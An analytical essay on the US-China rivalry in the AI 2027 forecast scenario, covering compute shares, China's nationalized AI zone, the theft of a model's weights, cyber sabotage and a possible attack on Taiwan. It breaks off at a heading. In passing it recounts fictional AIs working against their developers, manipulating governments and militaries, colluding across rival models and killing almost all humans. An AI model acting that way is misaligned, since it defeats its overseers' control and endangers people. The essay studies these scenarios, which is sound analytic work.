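# Escalation between the United States and China in the AI 2027 scenario

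## What is AI 2027, and why does China fall behind in it?

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published it online on April 3, 2025, and it runs from the middle of that year to 2030. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, which uses each AI it builds to speed up research on the next one. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, meaning a system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, in December 2027 in one version of the story and April 2028 in the other. An imaginary Chinese company, DeepCent, trails it by a few months, and most of what the United States and China do to each other in the story results from that gap. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) invented both companies to avoid singling out a real one. For DeepCent, they had DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba in mind, among others.

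Five people wrote AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who published a similar exercise, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. By the team's own account it got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT it correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Scott Alexander, a blogger, recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that OpenAI then hired Kokotajlo, that they split in mid-2024, and that Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to write the promised sequel. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard computer science student. Lifland told Daniel Filan (2026), in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP, that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, that Larsen joined about six months later, that Dean made the compute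 and security forecasts, and that Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them readable.

The team wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking "what would happen next". They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the following period, and so on until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which players take the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. They first wrote the ending in which everyone dies, then a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

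Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that they aim at predictive accuracy and that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation." This applies to the hopeful branch too. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending. Lifland told Filan that they had tried for a while to write a good ending in which solving alignment (getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend) takes longer than two or three months, but had trouble finding geopolitical assumptions for it that seemed realistic.

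Lifland says the AI 2027 team wrote down roughly what they thought most likely on the large points, including the timing and the government's involvement. He accepts that most of the details are individually improbable. He also points out that if some drastic event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the most likely course month by month will never include it, even though the chance of at least one such event over the story's five years is about 84 percent. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more of these events. This matters for the scenario's account of war and peace, because a war is the kind of event this method leaves out.

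The forecast also becomes less certain for later dates. Through 2026 it extrapolates existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. For 2027 the team gave a rough median guess and thought that events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. Nearly every hostile step between the two countries happens in this less certain period. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that its median estimates were somewhat later.

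### Weights, compute and the progress multiplier

The rivalry depends on three things, including model weights and compute. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Compute is the processing power available for training and running AI. AI 2027 measures it in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

The progress multiplier measures how much faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week of research yields as much progress as a week and a half without AI. The figure includes the time that experiments take to run, so it is lower than the speed-up in writing code alone. It excludes growth in compute, which Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate accounts for about half of ordinary AI progress. If AI help multiplies only the algorithmic half by *m*, the total pace is about (*m* + 1)/2 times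 normal. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about 5.5 times as fast, and a multiplier of 25 about 13 times.

The multiplier makes a short lead matter more. A company with a multiplier of 25 does about 50 months of algorithmic research, at the old pace, in two months, so a rival two months behind it is more than four years of research behind. This is why officials in Washington and Beijing come to believe, in August 2027, that a small gap in AI will soon be a critical gap in military power.

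### The rivalry in numbers

In AI 2027, China holds about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. The scenario's footnotes put China's stock at the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100s, up from 1.5 million a year earlier. The increase comes from 2 million Huawei 910C chips (equivalent to 800,000 H100s), about 60,000 smuggled Nvidia GB300s (450,000), and about a million weaker chips that China imports legally (250,000).

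By August 2027 China's stock of AI chips has grown to more than 8 million, judging by the footnotes, but its share of the world total has fallen to 10 percent because the rest of the world has bought chips faster. OpenBrain has 20 percent, and all American companies together have 70 percent. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and its AIs give it a multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25. DeepCent progresses at about half OpenBrain's pace, which is close to what the formula above gives.

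China's lag shrinks from six months to two in the same year that its position becomes desperate. The whole drop comes in February 2027, when Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model Agent-2. The stolen model also speeds up DeepCent's own research, but a shortage of compute keeps DeepCent slower than OpenBrain, so the gap widens again. In the race ending, one of the story's two branches, the lag is three months by November.

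In AI 2027, China falls behind mainly because it has less compute than the United States. Export controls keep the best chips out, and until 2026 the state has given its AI companies little support. With less compute, Chinese companies train weaker models, and once models do the research, weaker models find fewer improvements. China's chips also vary in make and age, which makes them harder to wire together and program than a uniform stock of Nvidia chips, though the stolen Agent-2 helps DeepCent overcome most of this disadvantage within about a month.

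In AI 2027, China can't make up for its shortage of chips with clever researchers, as DeepSeek is often said to have done, because by late 2027 AI systems do all the research on both sides. Compute therefore limits the number of researchers as well as the number of experiments. In June 2027 OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of its model Agent-3 on 6 percent of its compute and uses another 25 percent for experiments. A rival with half the chips can run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments. This argument depends on AI replacing human researchers almost completely. If people still supplied the decisive ideas in 2027, a 10 percent share of compute would be much less of a handicap.

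### Nationalization and the Centralized Development Zone

China responds by concentrating its AI resources. In mid-2026 the General Secretary, who has long distrusted software companies and preferred factories, gives in to the hawks in his party and starts nationalizing Chinese AI research. Nationalization begins with a system for sharing information. Over about a year, the best researchers merge into a collective under DeepCent that pools its insights, data and computing power. By the end of 2026, the members share model weights and divide tasks between their data centers.

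The collective is based at the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), a new data center with secure offices and housing at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. At the start, the collective uses almost half of China's AI compute. The rest has other uses, such as running social networks' recommendation systems, or is scattered across small clusters. More than 80 percent of new chips go to the CDZ. The site has enough electricity for the largest single cluster in the world, but China is at least a year away from having enough chips to fill it. The CDZ holds 40 percent of China's compute in February 2027, equivalent to 2 million H100s, and 60 percent in August, equivalent to 5 million.

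The short summary on the AI 2027 site overstates the CDZ's compute. It gives the CDZ 10 percent of the world's total, but in the full text that is the share for all of China, and the CDZ has 60 percent of it. The full text also describes "almost all" Chinese compute as working for DeepCent by August 2027, but the figures in the accompanying footnote add up to 75 percent.

Centralization lets China isolate its most important machines from outside networks, so American cyberattacks in early 2027 do little immediate damage. It also puts most of the national effort in one place, and AI 2027 lists that single point of failure among DeepCent's risks.

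### The branch and the steps of escalation

In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model. The scenario then splits into two branches, one for each outcome of the committee's 6–4 vote.

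In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's aims and wins the trust of the American government. The Chinese model, DeepCent-2, is just as disloyal to China. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it with Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but the researchers can see how, and its successors, Safer-2 to Safer-4, are loyal to the committee. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay, and the President restores it by giving OpenBrain the compute of its American competitors. In both endings, the two countries agree to a treaty enforced by a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. The table lists the steps by which they escalate or draw back.

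| When | Path | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Common | China begins to nationalize AI research and creates the CDZ; Party members discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan |
| February 2027 | Common | China steals Agent-2's weights |
| February 2027 | Common | The President authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent; both sides move military assets around Taiwan |
| August 2027 | Common | Washington tightens chip export controls and asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centers |
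| August 2027 | Common | Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan; Chinese overtures for an arms control treaty fail |
| **October 2027** | **Branch** | **The committee votes 6–4, to keep using Agent-4 (race) or to slow down (slowdown)** |
| November 2027 | Race | China offers unprecedented concessions for a pause; the President refuses |
| 2028 | Race | Each side's AI convinces its military that the other is building terrifying weapons; both arm |
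| 2029 | Race | Both governments agree to end the buildup and hand over to Consensus-1 |
| Mid-2030 | Race | Consensus-1 kills almost all humans with biological weapons |
| November 2027 | Slowdown | The President concentrates half the world's AI compute in OpenBrain |
| December 2027 | Slowdown | China considers war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown; the diplomats agree on nothing |
| February 2028 | Slowdown | The President chooses to race for victory; American cyberattacks slow Chinese progress by 40 percent |
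| June 2028 | Slowdown | A summit stalls over American claims that DeepCent-2 is misaligned |
| July 2028 | Slowdown | The two AIs bargain, and both governments accept a treaty |
| August 2028 | Slowdown | Both sides begin replacing their chips with ones that run only treaty-compliant AI |
| About 2030 | Slowdown | AI systems sabotage the suppression of protests in China, and a bloodless coup ends Communist Party rule |

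### The forecast against events

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first part of their own work on February 12, 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number they had predicted, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the story, and they concluded that progress ran at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. They preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute. Averaging the predictions one by one gives 75 percent.

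Growth in compute mostly kept to the schedule in AI 2027, except perhaps in the size of the largest single training run. OpenAI's annualized revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than a company does in the scenario. In a later exchange on the website Second Thoughts, a member of the team wrote that revenue was by then further ahead of the forecast and that valuation was about level with it.

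The speed-up of AI research was behind the scenario's forecast, which puts it at a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. This number matters most for the conflict with China because the fear of a small lead depends entirely on it. Much of the shortfall came from the team lowering its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, so it is weaker evidence of slow progress than it looks.

The AI Futures Project calculated that if the 65 percent pace held, the takeoff that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With an expected slowdown in the growth of compute and research staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Applying the 65 percent pace to the conflict with China would move the nationalization of Chinese research from mid-2026 to early 2027, the theft of Agent-2 to about February 2028, and the Pentagon's plan for strikes to about November 2028. On that timetable, the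 absence of a Chinese national AI project in October 2026 would not yet count against the forecast. But political decisions don't have to follow the pace of AI progress, and a government could act on expectations well before the capabilities arrive.

The grading stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't cover the 12 percent share, the six-month lag or the CDZ. But Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the top American companies were zero to two months apart, while the scenario puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. If the companies are that close, a Chinese company six months behind would trail several of them at once, and stealing from or sabotaging one would remove less of the American advantage. A President would also find it harder to choose which company should receive the others' chips.

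The rest of the scenario's account of China depends on the country's share of compute, which more smuggling would change only slightly. If smugglers brought in twice as many chips as AI 2027 assumes, China's stock in mid-2026 would rise from 3 million to 3.45 million H100 equivalents, and its share from 12 percent to just under 14. Doubling legal imports of weak chips would add less than a percentage point. Legal sales of the best chips would matter far more. The scenario counts one GB300 as 7.5 H100s, so selling China 400,000 of them would double its stock. American export policy therefore affects this part of the scenario more than smuggling or Huawei does, and that policy was still uncertain when the forecast was made in April 2025.

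China's lag is harder to check, because the scenario compares the best models inside the companies, while outsiders mostly compare released ones. In reality, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and it was competitive with OpenAI's o1 of December 2024, which suggests a gap of one month. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the true gap was wider, since OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and had something comparable in-house well before its release. This discrepancy would grow in the scenario's 2027, when OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself and sells the public a smaller model. A narrow gap between public models is therefore compatible with the scenario, so this part is difficult to refute from outside.

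### How readers took it

Lifland told Filan that the team chose to write a story partly because a wide audience would read it to the end, and that this largely worked. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio recommends AI 2027 on its site, praising it for helping readers notice important questions but warning that nobody can predict the future. US Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read it.

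One complaint about the reception of *AI 2027* is that readers took it as a warning about China more than about unsafe AI. The plot partly supports that reading, since China steals the model, and "China is only a few months behind" is the argument that prevails over caution at OpenBrain in September, October and November 2027. But only three of the eight takeaways listed on the AI 2027 site concern the international rivalry. The other five concern what superintelligent systems will do, who will control them and how little the public will know. In the race ending, China does not win, and an AI descended from both countries' models kills everyone. The General Secretary is the leader who takes the evidence of misalignment seriously in that branch. He offers concessions, and the American President turns them down on OpenBrain's advice.

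## How does China steal the American model, and what does the theft change?

In mid-2026, as it nationalizes its AI research, China steps up its plans to steal OpenBrain's model weights. For years, its spies have taken the company's algorithmic secrets, which are methods for making training more efficient, and a person can memorize many of them. The weights are harder to steal because they are a file of several terabytes on a guarded server. China's hackers think they can get the file with help from spies inside the company, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. The leadership in *AI 2027* therefore has to choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, at the risk that OpenBrain's defenses will have become too strong.

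By the scenario's figures, China gains much more by waiting to steal Agent-2 than by stealing Agent-1. In early 2026 Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 50 percent faster, and by January 2027 an improved version doubles the pace. Agent-2 triples it. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, puts DeepCent's multiplier at 1.5 at the end of 2026, before it has any stolen model. Stealing Agent-1 could have raised that to about 2, while stealing Agent-2 could double it to 3. OpenBrain has also released Agent-1 to the public by then, so China could probably get some use out of it without stealing it.

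The cost of waiting depends on how fast OpenBrain's security improves.

### The security levels

AI 2027 measures security on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get at a model's weights. It then defined five levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the levels as rough benchmarks, not a compliance standard.

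Under Dean's more exact definition for the scenario, a company reaches a level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping that class of attacker from copying its best model in under two months. The last two columns show the levels he assigns to the two fictional companies at his checkpoints.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000, several days | Already past it in 2024 | December 2025 |
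| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000, several weeks | December 2024 and 2025 | Passes it during 2026 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, company insiders | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 people | December 2026, April 2027 | December 2026 |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million, a year, about 100 people | August 2027 | April and August 2027 |
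| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people | December 2027 | December 2027 |

In February 2027 OpenBrain is at SL3, which by RAND's definitions is too weak to stop even an ordinary state operation, so the theft should succeed. Dean thinks companies end up in this position because better security gets in the way of research. He assumes that about 1,000 people at a leading company work with the weights every day, and expects companies to accept tighter restrictions only once the models speed up research enough to be worth protecting. DeepCent tightens its security earlier because it fears American sabotage, and having a single site makes this easier.

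### The theft of Agent-2

OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government in February 2027. Defense officials are most interested in its hacking ability, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, but the President listens to tech industry advisers who oppose the idea and only adds security requirements to the company's Pentagon contract. Beijing orders the theft before those requirements can improve security.

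AI 2027 describes a theft that relies on speed rather than stealth. An insider with legitimate access, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, gives the attackers a way in. They copy a file of about 2.5 terabytes, and the active part of the theft takes less than two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer and the company tells the White House, but by then the weights are gone. Russia tries to steal the model at about the same time and fails because it started too late and had infiltrated the wrong places.

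The stolen file looks too small. The scenario gives Agent-2 five trillion parameters at half precision, which normally means two bytes each, or 10 terabytes in total. Dean's own table puts frontier models at 8 terabytes in December 2026 and 10 in April 2027, even at one byte per parameter. RAND lists the models' size among the factors that make theft easier to notice or prevent, so a file four times as large as the scenario's would make the operation slower and riskier. This doesn't make the theft implausible, since a patient attacker could take longer, but the two-hour figure deserves little weight.

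Much more depends on how soon Washington finds out. RAND notes that most known advanced intruders went undiscovered for years. Dean asked ten participants at a security workshop how likely the American government would be to find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027, and they gave a 47 percent chance. He raised this estimate because the government in the story is paying close attention. If Washington had learned of the theft a year later, it would not have retaliated in February, and OpenBrain would probably have had worse security when it finished Agent-3 in March.

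### Why the theft doesn't close the gap

Dean's estimates of the two companies' progress multipliers show how long the benefit lasts:

| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 (race ending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| DeepCent as a share of OpenBrain | 75% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

The stolen model lets DeepCent keep up with a sudden acceleration for a few months, but DeepCent has only a fixed copy, while OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day and has Agent-3 within weeks. By August DeepCent has tested, deployed and further trained Agent-2, but with less compute it still moves at half OpenBrain's pace.

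*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that rivals who steal model weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage." In AI 2027, the theft gains China only about four months, because China is short of chips as well as models.

Beijing could try again, but OpenBrain has closed many of the fast connections out of its data centers. According to the scenario's footnotes, copying the file the same way would now take more than three months. DeepCent is only two months behind, so the stolen model would be out of date when it arrived. A billion-dollar operation might still work, though American intelligence agencies are confident that they would detect it in advance. In August the doves in Beijing propose another attempt anyway, perhaps by physically infiltrating a data center.

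Algorithmic secrets leak for longer. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, tells Beijing about the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 until August, when the government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches him. Dean assumes that 0.5 to 1 percent of the people with access to such secrets are compromised. He takes the lower figure from the rate of spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND paper (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), adapts the security levels to this problem and concludes that cyber defenses alone can't protect an idea that someone can pass on in a short conversation. Protection against the strongest states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work, and some of these measures might take years to prepare. In May 2027, OpenBrain's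 employees are still going to parties and sharing houses with staff from other AI companies.

### Cyber retaliation and sabotage

After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. By May, anyone working on the company's models must get a security clearance within two months. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and some who sympathize with AI safety, the last group for fear that they might become whistleblowers. The clearance rule, meant to stop Chinese spying, therefore also removes some of the people most likely to object when Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned.

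The President also authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but the isolated CDZ withstands them. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious.

This retaliation slows China very little. Dean estimates that American sabotage takes away 2 percent of DeepCent's progress multiplier in December 2026, 3 percent in April 2027 and 10 percent in August. The multiplier itself rises from 1.5 to 4 between December and April. So Beijing has no reason to regret the theft, and the attacks give it one more reason to move everything it can into the CDZ. China sabotages OpenBrain too, but its AI hackers are weaker and never slow the company by more than 5 percent.

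Sabotage becomes much more effective in the slowdown ending. In December 2027 OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of similar ability and are in what the scenario calls a "cyberwarfare deadlock," yet American attacks and the threat of them slow DeepCent by about 25 percent. By February 2028 OpenBrain has regained a small lead and can use hundreds of thousands of AI agents against the CDZ, and sabotage slows DeepCent by 40 percent. The CDZ itself is so well defended that the most promising targets are outside it, such as its supplies of chips and power.

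A 25 percent slowdown seems too high for two evenly matched sides, judging by Dean's estimates. Dean's ten workshop participants thought that for sabotage to extend the American lead by a month within three months, American AI would need to handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as China's AI could. In August 2027 OpenBrain's advantage on this measure is only fourfold, and Dean puts the slowdown at 10 percent. Two things could explain the higher figure. After the President concentrates American compute, OpenBrain has five times as much as DeepCent and can run many more attackers. Much of the slowdown also comes from China's own caution, since DeepCent has to check each dataset many times in case someone has tampered with it. But Dean also tentatively expected cyber conflict to favor the defender more as 2028 went on, while in the scenario's slowdown ending the American advantage is growing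 in February 2028.

The 40 percent figure may matter more than the scenario suggests. In February 2028 OpenBrain's Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200 and DeepCent-1 has 150. If the 150 already includes the effect of sabotage, and Kokotajlo and colleagues measure that effect as Dean does, DeepCent-1 would have reached 250 without the sabotage, putting China ahead. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute OpenBrain's lead to its compute, but on this reading the lead also depends on continuous attacks on a nuclear-armed rival's most important project.

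### How secure are the real companies?

Dean estimated that in December 2024 companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2, and that Google might have been at SL3. Outsiders have to guess because the companies don't publish their levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, mentioned that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, although even RAND's benchmark for SL2 requires a company to keep them only on servers. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard did not cover state programs that specifically target the company.

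In a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team put part of the blame on incentives. Of the 27 people who answered Dean's poll at a security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 thought that a state would most likely steal a frontier model from an American company before 2030. Seventeen thought that no company would reach SL5 unless the government required or strongly encouraged it and also helped. The sample is small, and people who attend such a workshop are probably more worried than most security professionals.

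The scenario's estimate of SL3 for early 2027 therefore looks reasonable, perhaps generous, but SL5 by December 2027 looks optimistic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to spell out the requirements, appeared only in 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author of RAND's report on weights, calls for a national program to work on hardware, software, personnel and facilities. In Dean's poll, 15 of the 27 doubted that the government could get a company to SL5 within six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion. If the real companies stay at SL3 or SL4 for longer than OpenBrain does, China might be able to steal more than one model.

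The known thefts are smaller than the one in the scenario. RAND found one clear case, and arguably a second, in which outsiders got hold of one of the most capable models of its time. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024, but neither was a state operation. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems that hold its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers while involved with technology companies in China.

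Chinese state hackers also appear to have used American AI without stealing it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. All of this supports the scenario's premise that China wants the technology and has people in position to get it. It is weaker evidence that China could steal a frontier model's weights, since none of these operations did so.

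### Copying a model by training on its answers

American companies complain more often about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models. In the scenario, OpenBrain makes its cheap public model, Agent-3-mini, by distilling Agent-3. The companies object when competitors distill their models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in restricting Chinese rivals.

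RAND lists distillation among its 38 routes to a model's weights, but distilling a model yields less than stealing it. Someone who steals the weights has the model itself. He can run it without its owner's monitoring, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and build the next model from it. He needs only computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which he can perhaps work out from the weights. Someone who distills a model still has to build his own, which takes chips, data and skill, and the copy usually picks up only part of the original's abilities. He also can't distill a model that its owner keeps in-house.

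That last limit is why distillation can't replace the theft in AI 2027. OpenBrain never sells Agent-2, so China can get it only by stealing the weights. OpenBrain does sell Agent-3-mini, which is released in July 2027 and is better than a typical OpenBrain employee, yet DeepCent doesn't train on its answers in the story. A real Chinese company almost certainly would, if the accusations of 2025 and 2026 are even roughly right. The benefit might be modest, since DeepCent already has Agent-2 and OpenBrain could limit suspicious accounts, but it would slightly narrow the gap between the two companies during months when that gap is growing in the scenario.

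### Would Washington stop at cyberattacks?

The United States has usually answered espionage, even on a very large scale, without using force. Soviet spies took the design of the atomic bomb from the Manhattan Project, and the United States responded by prosecuting the spies it could reach and building up its own arsenal. Officials blamed China for the theft of more than 20 million people's records from the Office of Personnel Management, but the Obama administration announced no specific penalty. In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets. When Russian intelligence used SolarWinds software to get into federal agencies, the Biden administration imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats.

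The closest precedent for the President's decision in February 2027 is probably from the early 1980s. A KGB officer gave French intelligence documents on how the Soviet Union was acquiring Western technology, and the French shared them with Washington. According to Gus Weiss, an American official who worked on the case, the CIA then arranged for Soviet buyers to get flawed designs and parts. The sabotage was a response to technology theft, and it didn't lead to a military confrontation.

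Cyber retaliation is therefore a believable response, if anything more aggressive than usual. It's stranger that the scenario leaves out indictments, expulsions and sanctions, the milder steps that would normally come first. The administration tightens chip export controls only in August, six months after the theft. The movement of forces around Taiwan has no obvious parallel in these cases. It makes more sense if Taiwan is already tense, and a footnote mentions an arms buildup there as one of the crises that might be occupying the President that month.

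These precedents may not apply to a stolen AI. The most worrying comparison is the Soviet bomb, because it ended an American monopoly and Washington still didn't attack. But American leaders could tolerate a Soviet bomb because they expected to deter its use. In August 2027, officials are asking whether a country with a six-month lead in AI could leave its opponent blind and defenseless. If they had believed that in February, when the theft took place, they might have seen it as the loss of a decisive weapon, and past espionage would be a much weaker guide to their response. In the scenario, they still find superintelligence hard to take seriously in February, so a theft discovered in the autumn of 2027 would be more dangerous.

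## Why does China weigh an attack on Taiwan and not carry it out?

China could also reduce the American lead in AI by cutting off the supply of chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the best AI chips for Nvidia and other American designers, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. Beijing claims the island as part of China and has never ruled out taking it by force. In *AI 2027*, Chinese officials consider an attack at several points over about eighteen months, but China never carries one out.

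### Taiwan in the story

Taiwan first comes up in mid-2026, as China starts to nationalize its AI research. Some Party members want extreme measures against the West's chip advantage and discuss a blockade or a full invasion. They reach no decision, and the story turns to the plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. After the theft of Agent-2 and the American cyberattacks of February 2027, both countries move forces around the island.

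By August 2027 the hawks in Beijing have a stronger case. TSMC still supplies more than 80 percent of American AI chips, Washington has just tightened its export controls, and China has lost its last spy at OpenBrain. The hawks urge unspecified action against Taiwan, while the doves prefer another theft.

After the story splits in October, the race ending doesn't mention Taiwan again. The slowdown ending mentions it once more, in December 2027, when China is considering war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the Chinese "were prepping to invade Taiwan anyway." Diplomats count war among their options, but the two governments end up doing nothing. By October 2028, after the treaty, people are watching films and playing video games about the war that didn't happen.

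The word "anyway" suggests that China had reasons beyond AI to prepare, and that it probably began before the October vote. If so, China is also preparing to invade in the race ending, where its position is worse. In November 2027 the General Secretary fears that the United States could use AI to bring down his government, and the President has just refused his offer of a pause. An attack would make most sense to Beijing at this point, but AI 2027 doesn't mention Taiwan here.

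AI 2027 doesn't explain why China holds back, either in its main text or in its 23 appendices. In the race ending, a reader can infer a reason for 2028 and after, when Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 advise the two militaries and neither AI wants to fight the other. That reason doesn't apply to the autumn of 2027, when people still make the decisions in Beijing. In the slowdown ending, China wants an agreement, and invading Taiwan would probably have ended the talks. But the talks fail in December, and in February 2028 the President decides to race for victory, hoping that China won't go to war after all. China doesn't go to war, and AI 2027 doesn't explain why.

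The omission may simply follow from the team's method of writing down the likeliest next step, which tends to leave out wars.

### What a cutoff would achieve

China would gain little from capturing Taiwan's chip factories. In *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a blogger who claims no expertise on China expects that one side or the other would destroy much of the industry in a shooting war. Even intact factories would need TSMC's engineers, who might refuse to cooperate, and a steady supply of foreign machines and parts. The realistic gain for China is that the United States would lose the chips too.

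Suppose that American compute doubles every year, about the growth rate in the scenario, and that 80 percent of new chips stop arriving on the day China attacks. After *t* years, the United States would have 2^*t* times its starting compute without the cutoff and 1 + 0.2 × (2^*t* − 1) times with it. After three months, it would have 1.04 times its starting compute instead of 1.19 times, a loss of 13 percent. After a year, it would have 1.2 times instead of 2 times, a loss of 40 percent.

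China would lose chips as well. By the scenario's figures, 47 percent of the computing power China adds in the year to mid-2026 comes from smuggled or legally imported chips, mostly Nvidia designs that TSMC makes. The last two columns of the table show the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, starting from seven to one in August 2027. In the first, China keeps all of its supply, and in the second it loses that 47 percent.

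| Time since the cutoff | US stock without it | US stock with it | US loss | US lead if China loses nothing | US lead if China loses its imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.19 | 1.04 | 13% | 6.1 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 1.08 | 23% | 5.4 to 1 | 6.2 to 1 |
| 1 year | 2.00 | 1.20 | 40% | 4.2 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 18 months | 2.83 | 1.37 | 52% | 3.4 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 2 years | 4.00 | 1.60 | 60% | 2.8 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |

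An attack on Taiwan in August 2027 would start a war with the United States, delay American AI research only modestly, and leave China still behind. In the race ending, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence that December, and by then the chip cutoff would have reduced US compute by about 17 percent. If research slowed in proportion, OpenBrain's research multiplier would fall from 25 to about 21, while DeepCent's is 10.

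The President could also make up OpenBrain's loss at once. The U.S. government already has a contingency plan to give OpenBrain the data centers of its American competitors if the country's lead is in danger, which would raise the company's share of world compute from 20 percent to 50. If OpenBrain had 20 units of compute in August 2027, a year later it would have 40 without a war, 24 with the cutoff, and 60 with the cutoff and its competitors' data centers. An attack meant to weaken OpenBrain could therefore leave it with more compute than it would have had without a war, at the expense of the rest of the American industry.

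I suspect the calculation overstates the effect in the first months, because chips already on their way would keep arriving for a while. TSMC also makes some chips in Arizona, so not all of the 80 percent is made in Taiwan. But a war in the region would also interrupt shipments of memory, servers and other parts, and China could use cyberattacks against the factories in the United States. The later rows depend on how fast other manufacturers could replace TSMC. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that they would need 20 months to catch up, and a much more pessimistic one in which world production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

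### Earlier or later would have been better

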